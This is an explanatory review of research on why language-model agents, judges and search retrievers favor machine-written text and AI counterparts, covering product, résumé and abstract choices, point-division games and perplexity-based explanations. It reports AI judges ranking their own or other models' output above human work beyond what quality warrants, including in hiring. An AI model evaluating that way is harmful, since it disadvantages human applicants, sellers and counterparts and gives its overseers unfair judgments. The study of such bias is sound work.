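# Why AI agents favor machine-produced content and machine counterparts

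## The behavior to be explained, and the terms needed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People first used these programs mostly to write, but now also use them to make choices, such as which product to buy or which research paper to read. A language model agent is a language model set up to make choices or take actions for a user or in a game. Researchers have reported that such agents often pick machine-written text over human-written text, and that in some games they treat a counterpart (the other party in a game, negotiation or exchange) differently when the instructions describe it as an AI. Researchers disagree about why, partly because the two observations may be largely unrelated.

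Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to choose between two unsigned advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and the other by a language model. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 109 products from an e-commerce site. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reduced each human advertisement to a list of features. Language models then wrote new advertisements from those lists, so that both versions described the same goods, and a model had to recommend one of the two. According to the preprint *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the researchers told the model that the client wanted a decision and that it must choose exactly one, even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". They showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

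In the other case, from *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents divided points between pairs of recipients. The agent gets a table with thirteen columns, each a different split, and picks one. In one table, the first column gives 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, the seventh gives 12 to each, and the last gives 7 and 18. Suppose one recipient is another AI agent and the other belongs to a group that the instructions describe as entirely human. An even-handed agent should stay near the middle of the table, so consistently picking columns toward one end counts as favoring.

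The shopping assistant gets prose and no identities. The agent with the points gets identities and no prose.

### From next-word prediction to a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

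A model makes judgments by the same procedure. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive sentence, one can give the model a prompt that ends just before the answer and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". Many current models write out some reasoning first, but the verdict is still a token with a probability. One can also measure the probability that the model assigns to each token in a finished text. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number, which is low when the text is easy for that model to predict.

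An LLM judge is a language model asked to score texts or choose between them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls the scoring of one text at a time pointwise evaluation and the comparison of two texts pairwise evaluation. The shopping assistant is a pairwise judge in all but name. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, read the strength of a pairwise verdict from the probabilities of the two answer tokens:

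score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, A scores 0.75. The researchers then swap the two texts and average the two scores for each. For pointwise ratings, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) asked the model for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. *LLMs-as-Judges* warns that a text rated 5 on its own can lose a direct comparison to a text rated 4. Evidence from ratings therefore does not automatically carry over to choices.

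An authorship label is a statement, true or false, of who or what wrote a text. It can be a full sentence in the prompt or just a filename. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gave models identical documents with filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". In a blind condition, the judge gets no authorship or identity label.

False labels let experimenters vary an item's stated source independently of the item itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score sets of story ingredients that the models themselves or other models had selected. The judge saw each set under both labels, "your own selection" in one condition and "another language model" in the other, so one of the two was always false. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the label by changing it on a fixed item,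 and the effect of the item by changing it under a fixed label. A blind condition removes only the stated identity, so a model may still be able to tell from the prose whether the author was a machine or a human.

### Four things "favoring machines" can mean

The phrase covers at least four patterns of behavior, and a model can show any one of them without the rest.

Favoring machine-produced content can mean preferring machine-styled text. An AI judge with this preference would reward smooth, evenly organized prose. In a blind test, it would pick the machine's advertisement, but it would pick a human copywriter's just as readily if she wrote that way. It would rank its own writing no higher than another model's, ignore bylines, and divide points equally between human and machine counterparts.

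Self-preference is a model favoring its own output over that of other models or people, beyond what quality warrants. Same-family preference extends this favoritism only to models from the same developer's series. General machine preference is a model favoring text or counterparts from any language model over human ones. A judge could show self-preference without general machine preference if it put its own summaries first but ranked human summaries above those of every other model.

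A third possibility is that the model prefers whatever carries an "AI" label. If a judge raises its score for one of Popov's documents when the filename mentions ChatGPT, style cannot be the reason, because the words are the same. That judge might still choose the human text in a blind test, while another might choose the machine's text blind but lower its score once a label identifies it as machine-written.

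Another behavior is playing differently toward AI counterparts. An agent that gives 18 points to the AI recipient and 6 to the human does this without evaluating any writing, and it might judge essays fairly. An agent that bargains harder against AI counterparts would also fit the description, so the difference need not favor them.

Words like "prefer" and "recognize" describe a model's behavior here and don't imply that it has loyalties. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. In this sense, self-preference is a pattern in a model's choices, and self-recognition is the ability to tell text it wrote from text it did not write. A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. "Belief" and "expectation" should be read the same way when the subject is how a model plays a game.

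### Bias or good judgment

If the machine-written advertisements are better, a model that picks them may be choosing correctly. Bias is a departure from what quality warrants, so measuring it requires a standard of quality independent of the model's own judgment, and researchers have tried several.

Laurito and colleagues had human assistants choose blind between the same kinds of pairs, and they count as bias only the margin by which models pick the machine version more often than people do. They reason that any real sign of quality in the prose should also sway human readers. A model might pick up on something that people miss, a possibility acknowledged in the 2024 preprint. But the model in this test is choosing a product, and the product is the same whichever description it reads, so better writing is poor evidence of a better product. Writing is better evidence of quality for research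 papers, because an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing.

Even a clear bias could take two forms. The model may make a faulty inference, treating machine-style prose as evidence that the goods are better. Or it may have what Laurito and colleagues describe as a brute preference, choosing based on the author's identity regardless of what the goods are like.

Wataoka and colleagues also measure against human choices, but they ask whether a judge's errors lean in its own favor. They take the share of cases where the judge picks its own answer when humans prefer that answer, and subtract the share where it picks the other answer when humans prefer the other:

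bias = P(judge picks own | humans prefer own) − P(judge picks other | humans prefer other)

If the judge agrees with people in 90 of 100 cases where they prefer its own answer, and in 60 of 100 where they prefer the rival's, its bias is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A judge that errs at the same rate in both sets of cases has a bias of zero.

Researchers can assess self-preference without relying on human taste if the questions have checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

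This measure can still mistake bad grading for self-preference. A question that a model has answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so the model may also be unable to grade answers to that question and could choose its own wrong answer almost at random. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and keep the better rival answer in place. They define self-preference bias as how much more likely the judge is to back its own poor answer than an equally poor answer from a different model. If a judge backs its own wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the other model's with probability 0.35, only 0.05 is self-preference, and the remaining 0.35 is bad grading. Of these definitions, theirs seems the hardest to satisfy by accident, though it applies only to a model's treatment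 of its own text and does not measure favor toward machines in general.

### Preference or strategy

Games add a complication. An agent may treat AI and human counterparts differently without favoring either, because it expects them to act differently.

In a simple game, two players each choose "safe" or "joint". Safe earns 5 points whatever the other player does. Joint earns 10 if both players choose it and nothing otherwise. If the counterpart chooses joint with probability p, joint earns 10p on average, which beats safe when p is above 0.5. An agent that puts p at 0.7 for AI counterparts and 0.4 for humans will choose joint with the AI and safe with the human, even though it gives no weight to what the AI earns. If its estimate for humans is too low, a human who would have cooperated needlessly loses points because of a forecasting error. Correcting the forecast should change the agent's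 behavior, whereas a preference for AI counterparts would survive the correction.

Dividing points removes most of this, because the recipients only receive points, but it may not remove all of it. Every agent in the simulation by Wang and colleagues allocates points, so an agent might favor its own side because it expects the same treatment in return.

Psychologists devised the point-division task to study how people treat minimal groups, which are groups created by an arbitrary label, with no shared history or interest. In-group favoritism means treating members of one's own group better because they belong to it. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, distinguish it from hostility toward outsiders. A single choice from the points table cannot separate the two, because a choice that favors one recipient disadvantages the other.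 The labels "AI" and "human" are not minimal, because both words carry many associations from the text on which models train.

In the study of strategic behavior, a focal point is an option that two parties who cannot communicate each expect the other to choose. For example, two people who have agreed on a day to meet but not an hour might both choose noon. A convention is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to do the same.

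### Five candidate causes

Familiar wording and self-recognition can only affect how a model responds to text, so they can't explain the division of points. The choice of advertisement involves no counterpart that acts, so shared conventions and beliefs about rationality can't explain it. Group framing could in principle explain both, though in a blind test the model would first have to infer the author's identity from the prose. Several causes may also operate at once, and they differ in which change should make the favoring go away.

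1. Familiar wording: a model favors text that it finds easy to predict. Rewriting a text so that it becomes less predictable, with the content unchanged, should then remove its advantage no matter who wrote it.
2. Self-recognition: a model favors a text because it can tell that it wrote it. The advantage should disappear once the model can no longer tell, even if the text stays just as predictable.
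3. Identity labels and group framing: a model favors whatever the prompt places on its own side. If experimenters swap the labels and leave the texts or counterparts alone, the favor should move with the labels.
4. Beliefs about rationality: a model expects AI counterparts to reason more reliably than humans and plays accordingly. Good evidence that a particular human reasons equally well should close the gap, with the "human" label still in place.
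5. Shared conventions: a model expects a counterpart built like itself to settle on the same option when several would do equally well. The difference should vanish in games with only one sensible move, and also against an AI whose training gave it other habits, however rational that AI is.

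## Language models choosing machine-written descriptions over human ones

The shopping test was one of three experiments. In the published version, Laurito and colleagues used human-written descriptions of the 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models each wrote their own versions of these texts, and the same five then chose between the human and machine versions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

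The models that wrote the descriptions got different material in each experiment. For a product, a model got the title and a list of the product's features generated by GPT-4. For a paper, it got the full text without the abstract, and a word limit, because otherwise the machine abstracts came out two to three times as long as the human ones. For a film, it got only the title and year, so it relied on what it had learned about the film in training. The choosing models then had to recommend a product, pick one paper for a literature review, or recommend a film to buy. They answered in free text, a second query extracted the choice, and the researchers dropped answers with no clear choice.

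Research assistants did the same task blind, but only for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written version.

| Item and writer | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36 | 89 | 53 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 | 37 |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61 | 78 | 17 |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 | 11 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
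| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 | −1 |

The gap between the models' preferences and people's is by far the largest for product descriptions, the only case where people clearly leaned toward the human-written versions. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the human-written ones, but the models did so more often. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

Some older figures from the 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues still circulate. In that version, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the prompt used to write them. People chose those descriptions 28% of the time and GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. In the final version, the human figures are 36% and 61%.

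How often models preferred machine text depended a good deal on which model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the full grid of writers and choosers from the study's public records, which hold 21,828 valid choices, and matched every published value. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only between 55% and 76%. On products, models picked machine text 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when it was another model's, so they seem to prefer machine text in general rather than their own. Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

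### How position can hide a preference

Llama picked whichever product came first 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. This habit can't create a preference for machine text, because the machine text came first exactly half the time. It can hide one, though. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20% of cases, picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Half of the first group of choices land on machine text by chance, so the measured preference is:

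0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

A 90% preference shows up as 58%.

The 80% in this calculation must be the share of choices that position decides regardless of content. Such a model would pick the first item 90% of the time, because half of its content-based choices would also be the first item. The study's first-item rates therefore overstate the share of choices that position decides. If position only ever favors the first item, Llama's 73% first-item rate means that position decides about 46% of its choices.

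The records of some runs allow a more direct measurement. A model that picks the machine text in both orders is choosing by content, while one that picks the first text in both orders is choosing by position. In the 27 runs with the necessary records, Żatuchin found that position decided between 8% and 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%. Some models favored the second text instead. GPT-3.5 chose the second of two film summaries about nine times in ten when GPT-4 had written the machine version. Dropping the pairs decided by position changed a run's machine-text share by 14.5 points on average and by 42 at most. The new share still doesn't measure a model's preference exactly, since it includes only pairs where that preference was strong enough to outweigh its position bias.

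Leaving out unclear answers can push a result in either direction. GPT-3.5 gave no clear choice in more than a fifth of its film trials. The public records include three runs in which it judged GPT-4's film summaries, with 22, 94 and 142 unclear answers out of 500. The machine text's share in those runs was 54%, 66% and 70%, and the published figure comes from the last run. The film results are weak evidence because the share varied by 16 points between runs of the same test, which is more than any film gap in the table.

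### From a preference to a bias

To get from these percentages to a bias, one needs three premises:

1. The goods are the same.
2. The two descriptions carry equal information.
3. Human raters are a fair standard of quality.

If all three hold, the models' extra preference for machine text must come from bias, not from better goods, more facts or better writing.

The first premise is true by design, since both texts describe the same item. But this also means the client loses nothing whichever text the model picks. A seller would lose a sale to the bias only when different goods compete, and then prices and features also affect the choice. *AI–AI bias* doesn't measure how much the wording would matter compared with, say, a lower price.

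*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated shop. The agents chose among eight competing listings, first with the original descriptions and then after a second model had rewritten one of them. According to MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, one toilet paper listing gained more than 15% market share after the rewrite. However, the rewriting model had been told to appeal to the buyer agent and had seen the competitors' market shares. The result is therefore good evidence that wording can change which product an agent buys, but much weaker evidence that ordinary machine-written prose would do so.

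The second premise, that both descriptions give the same information, is less certain. GPT-4 was told to leave "flavor text" out of its feature list, and it may have left out a selling point or two as well. A model that reads a whole paper may include different findings in its abstract than the human-written abstract does. The premise is weakest for films, because one summary came from Wikipedia, the other came from a model's memory of the film, and the procedure didn't require them to cover the same events. However, the human raters read the same pairs, so any useful extra facts should have influenced their choices too, which partly answers this concern.

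The result therefore depends mostly on the human raters. Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 through an online job board, six for each set of texts, and they call the human test preliminary. In the preprint, people made 214 judgments about GPT-4's product descriptions. The margin of error would be about 6 points if every judgment were independent, but they weren't, because each person judged many pairs and one rater with unusual taste could shift the total. A gap of 53 points would hold up even if the margin of error were much larger, but I would not say that of a gap of 12.

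The human raters could answer "no preference", while the prompt pushed the models to choose. The preprint includes "no preference" answers in the human total but excludes unclear answers from models. On that count, the raters chose GPT-4's product text in 59 of 214 answers, or 28%. Excluding the "no preference" answers would raise that figure only slightly, to 30%. For GPT-4's abstracts, the human figure would rise from 60% to 65%, and GPT-4's lead over the raters would shrink from 17 points to under 12.

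Even with a larger sample, researchers would still have to decide whose preferences should be the standard. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare human and AI passages. When the AI had worked from examples in its prompt, the trained readers favored the human writing by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favored the AI writing. A model that always picked the AI passage would seem badly biased compared with the trained readers but only somewhat biased compared with the general readers.

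Using human choices as the baseline can also change which models appear biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human annotators on 30 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair formatted in markdown, such as headings and bullet points. Four judges chose the formatted text 17 to 40 points more often than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, roughly matched them, so its preference for markdown may reflect a gain in readability.

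Yu (2025) argued in a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models may be responding to quality, since human copy, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Yu also objected to describing the bias in terms of identity, because no prompt named an author and a preference for certain stylistic patterns would produce the same choices. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals and that academics put great effort into their abstracts. They accept that the models may be reacting to style, but still consider that a mistake.

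For products, the reply is convincing. If GPT-4's advertisements were better by a standard that shoppers share, people should have chosen them more than 36% of the time. People may discount sales talk more than models do, but exaggeration can't fully explain the models' preference. In the preprint, GPT-4 still chose the machine version 87% of the time when a plainer writing prompt did not ask for an attractive advertisement. For abstracts and films the reply is weaker, because people liked GPT-4's versions too. There is also no answer key to check the choices against, unlike in the work of Chen and colleagues, who found that a model's preference for its own answer is often justified.

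### Résumés

A preference for machine prose could keep someone from getting a job. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for this preference using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a new one from the rest. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

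The headline result needs some care. The version revised in June 2026 gives a self-preference bias of 67% to 82% for the larger models, where an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes, gave 68% to 88%. Neither range is the share of cases in which a model picked its own text. The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

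bias = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the human summary)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so GPT-4o's bias of 82% means it picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. A bias of 67% means a split of about 83% to 17%. A model with no preference would have a bias of zero, and the smallest model in the study, with one billion parameters, scored close to zero.

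These are also adjusted figures. The unadjusted bias ran from 26% to 98% in eight of the nine models. To control for quality, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that compares the two summaries within each pair. It accounts for their length, tone, grammar and word types, and for how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. The adjusted bias is the remaining preference for the model's own text. These measures only approximate quality, so if they miss part of what makes a summary good, a preference based on that part gets counted as bias.

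Differences in information are a bigger problem. In one of the sample sets in the paper's appendix, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for fixing network issues. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé lists a bachelor's degree, a second language and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The full résumés agree on all of this, but the judge was not given them and was told to compare relevance, skills and experience. A judge that ignored style could reasonably choose GPT-4o's summary.

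Eighteen annotators each judged 30 pairs of summaries blind, with three people assigned to each type of comparison. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries, even where annotators thought the human-written version was better. This check is limited because the annotators and models answered different questions, which may explain some of their disagreement. The annotators had a link to the full résumé and picked the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models picked the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé.

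The best evidence in the study comes from a follow-up test in which the models only polished the human summaries and were told not to add or remove anything. In the appendix's example, GPT-4o barely changed the text, replacing "expertise" with "experience" and smoothing a few phrases. Some smaller models added claims despite the instructions. Most models still preferred their own version, though the preference was weaker overall, and in some the bias remained above 90%. Extra qualifications can't easily explain the remaining preference, but better editing might.

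Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the judging model, and the model picked four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, with the widest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

The study suggests self-recognition as a cause but doesn't test for it. Telling the models not to consider whether a human or an AI had written a résumé cut the bias from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B. The same instruction told them to focus only on the quality of the content, so it may have worked by reducing the influence of style. Adding two small models with little bias and taking a majority vote also lowered the bias, but this doesn't show what caused it. "Self-preference" may also be the wrong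 name for the main result, because a model that favors all machine-written prose would also choose its own summary over a human's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

### Newer models and contrary results

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested more recent models on cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the judges also saw the candidate's CV, self-preference was small and uneven. DeepSeek V4 Flash overrated its own letters by 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini by 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no bias. For comparison, the judges scored strong candidates 2.25 points higher than moderate ones based on the CV alone. Models wrote every letter, so the experiment can't show whether these judges would favor machine-written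 letters over human ones.

Prose seemed to matter less once judges had facts to go on. With only the letter to read, judges scored the most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points above their average. When they also had the CV, no writer's advantage exceeded 0.12. The effects for advertisements and résumé summaries may have been so large partly because the judge had no separate source of facts.

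Results conflict when the text itself is being judged. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people scored human and AI stories without knowing which were which. Their scores differed significantly on only two of 11 qualities, both in the AI's favor. An LLM judge, also blind to the source, strongly favored the AI stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several qualities, including originality.

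Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found nothing of the kind. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Readers then chose the passage that better fitted the named style. Without labels, 13 models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, which is no preference at all, and people chose it 55.3% of the time. Measured as Laurito and colleagues measure it, the bias is about 6 points in favor of the human text. (Authorship labels changed the choices considerably, but that is a separate effect.)

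GPT-4 also wrote the advertisements that models chose 89% of the time, so models don't prefer its prose in every setting. One difference is that matching a named style gives the judge something definite to check. Another is that Queneau's book is famous, and the models may have been trained on its text or on discussions of it. If so, the human passages could have been as familiar to them as GPT-4's.

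## Familiar wording and the perplexity explanation

Researchers can measure how familiar a passage from Queneau is to a model. The usual measure is perplexity, which combines the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. If the writer swaps the first word for an odd synonym with a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 7.5.

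Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same paragraph can be easier for one model to predict than for another. It also depends on what comes before, since an answer is easier to predict after the question.

### Why machine text is predictable to other models

A model's own text is easy for it to predict because it generated each token according to its probability. That text is also easy for other models to predict, for less obvious reasons. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives two. The usual ways of generating text favor probable tokens, so rare wording seldom appears in the output. Training is also imperfect, and models lose some of the rarer kinds of human writing. In addition, developers train their models on much of the same text, so wording that is common for one model is probably common for the others.

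*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The machine versions had lower perplexity when measured with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Qwen3 8B, from a different developer, gave the same result in all 12 text collections.

A model's own text is even easier for it to predict. Wataoka and colleagues found that every judge they measured had lower average perplexity on its own answers than on other models' answers. Familiarity could therefore explain both a general preference for machine-written text and a stronger preference for the model's own text.

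### From predictable to preferred

The explanation has three steps:

1. Training makes some wording likely for the model.
2. Text that uses this wording is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low.
3. Because the text is easy to predict, the model gives it a higher score.

The first two steps are close to true by definition, so the third is the one that needs evidence. The judge's network computes predictions as it reads, so it contains information about how predictable the text is, even though the judge is asked about quality and isn't told its own perplexity. That information could affect the verdict, but it may not.

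Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects that were rare in the model's training data, so the model may handle it badly and score it low. A model could also learn to use predictability as a shortcut for judging quality, if predictable text was usually better in its training data. People similarly tend to find easily read statements more believable.

Low perplexity may accompany high scores without causing them, because both could result from the same training. Developers train chat models on answers that people liked, which makes similar answers more probable and may also teach the model what a good answer looks like. If training explains both, making a text less predictable would not lower its score as long as it still looked like a good answer.

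This kind of training can't be the only cause. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a judge picked its own answers with how often a panel of three other models picked them. Before it was trained as a chat assistant, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own answers 25.6 percentage points more often than the panel did. After that training, the gap was only 0.2 points. The earlier version may just be a poor judge, but it had not yet learned which answers people like.

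### The evidence from judges

The claim that perplexity drives self-preference comes from Wataoka and colleagues. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models whose answers appear in the data served as judges. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52 on the measure described earlier. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

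To look for a cause, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer. Token probabilities were available for six of the eight judges. Four of these six favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did: Koala, two versions of Vicuna, and a model from the Open Assistant project. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series did too.

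The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four judges, perplexity had about the same relationship to the verdict in both groups. This is the best evidence in the study that familiarity matters more than authorship, because a judge that favored its own text for some other reason should have treated the two groups differently.

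The evidence has some large gaps, though. The researchers couldn't get the necessary probabilities from GPT-4, so the perplexity explanation is untested for the model with by far the largest bias. The Open Assistant model is also a problem for the theory. It favored predictable answers more than people did and found its own answers easier to predict than others', yet its self-preference score was slightly below zero. And since models wrote every answer in the data, the study can't show directly that perplexity makes judges prefer machine text to human text.

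The researchers also measured perplexity but didn't vary it, so some other difference between the answers could explain the verdicts. In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gives the list, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers that follow the policies it learned in training. If so, the cause is a preference for a certain kind of answer, and low perplexity is only a trait those answers share.

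### Search systems that rank machine text higher

Most attempts to test perplexity as a cause come from research on search. A retriever is the part of a search system that finds documents for a query. Dense retrievers convert the query and each document to a list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the products to get a relevance score. Many start from BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, and are then trained on queries matched with relevant passages. The most widely used collection of these pairs is MS MARCO.

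A retriever scores each document separately and doesn't follow instructions or write out a decision, whereas a chat model choosing a product reads both descriptions together with a request. Perplexity can also mean something slightly different in research on retrievers, because BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it.

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" for retrievers' tendency to rank machine text above human text with the same meaning. They had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite scientific abstracts, and Llama 2 rewrite Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Retrievers ranked the rewrites higher, and so did the more elaborate models that re-order a retriever's first results. Dai and colleagues proposed that the rewrites' lower perplexity was part of the reason.

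Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. A retriever named ANCE ranked a correct human abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a correct machine rewrite first for 24.7%. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that older search methods that match words have no such consistent preference.

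### A causal test of perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues tried to show that perplexity itself causes the higher ranking. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures. At a lower temperature, a model picks less likely tokens less often, so its text is more predictable. ANCE gave higher average scores to the rewrites made at lower temperatures, and the correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets. Human annotators checked that the quality of the rewrites stayed similar. However, averaging removes most of the variation between documents, so the effect on any one document could still be very small.

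Small changes in meaning could also affect both perplexity and relevance. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was whether a human or a machine had written the document. They first predicted perplexity from authorship alone, and then estimated how the relevance score changed with that predicted perplexity. With only two kinds of author, the calculation comes down to a ratio:

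effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If machine text scores 0.3 higher and its perplexity is 10 points lower, the estimated effect is 0.3 / −10, or −0.03 per point of perplexity. The researchers made 18 estimates, one for each combination of six retrievers and three datasets. The ten statistically significant estimates were all negative, meaning that lower perplexity went with higher scores.

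This calculation is valid only if machine authorship affects the score solely through perplexity. If the rewrites are also better organized, for example, the ratio counts the benefit of better organization as an effect of perplexity. Dai and colleagues had already reported that machine rewrites had more focused meaning and less noise, which could easily help them match a query. The test therefore doesn't establish that perplexity is the cause, because it assumes there are no others.

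The researchers also used their estimates to correct the rankings, by subtracting the supposed effect of perplexity from each document's score. On the dataset where they had estimated the effect, ANCE went from favoring machine text by 21 points to favoring human text by 35. A correction of the right size would have brought the gap close to zero. Penalizing predictable documents helps human text, but so would penalizing any other feature that is more common in machine text.

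### What search training adds

*Perplexity Trap* also offers a mathematical explanation for the effect. Under simplifying assumptions, changes to a document's numerical representation that make its words easier to predict also tend to raise its relevance score. If learning to predict words were enough to produce the bias, retrievers should favor machine text even before training on labeled search examples.

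Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers often don't favor machine text before they are trained on MS MARCO. Before that training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a correct human abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a machine rewrite first for 22.7%. Afterward, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. When Contriever was trained on human-written Wikipedia passages instead, it strongly favored human passages, by 41.7% to 14.6%. When it was trained on machine rewrites of those passages, it favored machine passages, by 36.7% to 22.1%.

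They also measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves, by reattaching the part of BERT that predicts words. If perplexity explained the rankings, the more predictable version of a passage would usually have scored higher. For Contriever on scientific abstracts, this happened only 42.2% of the time before the MS MARCO training and 46.1% after it, compared with 50% by chance. The reattached part may no longer fit the network, which has since changed, and that would make the perplexity figures unreliable. Still, the retriever clearly favored machine text after training, and this measure of perplexity did not predict which passages it would favor.

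Huang and colleagues found a likely reason why the training matters. In MS MARCO, passages that people had marked as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection. A retriever can therefore learn that predictable text is more likely to be relevant, and apply this shortcut to machine text. All five retrievers trained mainly on such relevance labels favored machine text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Retrievers without this training had mixed preferences.

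But perplexity alone explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033. Most of those documents had little to do with the query, so the correlation could understate the role of perplexity when two passages have the same meaning. Still, the result suggests that the shortcut consists mainly of other features that relevant passages and machine text share.

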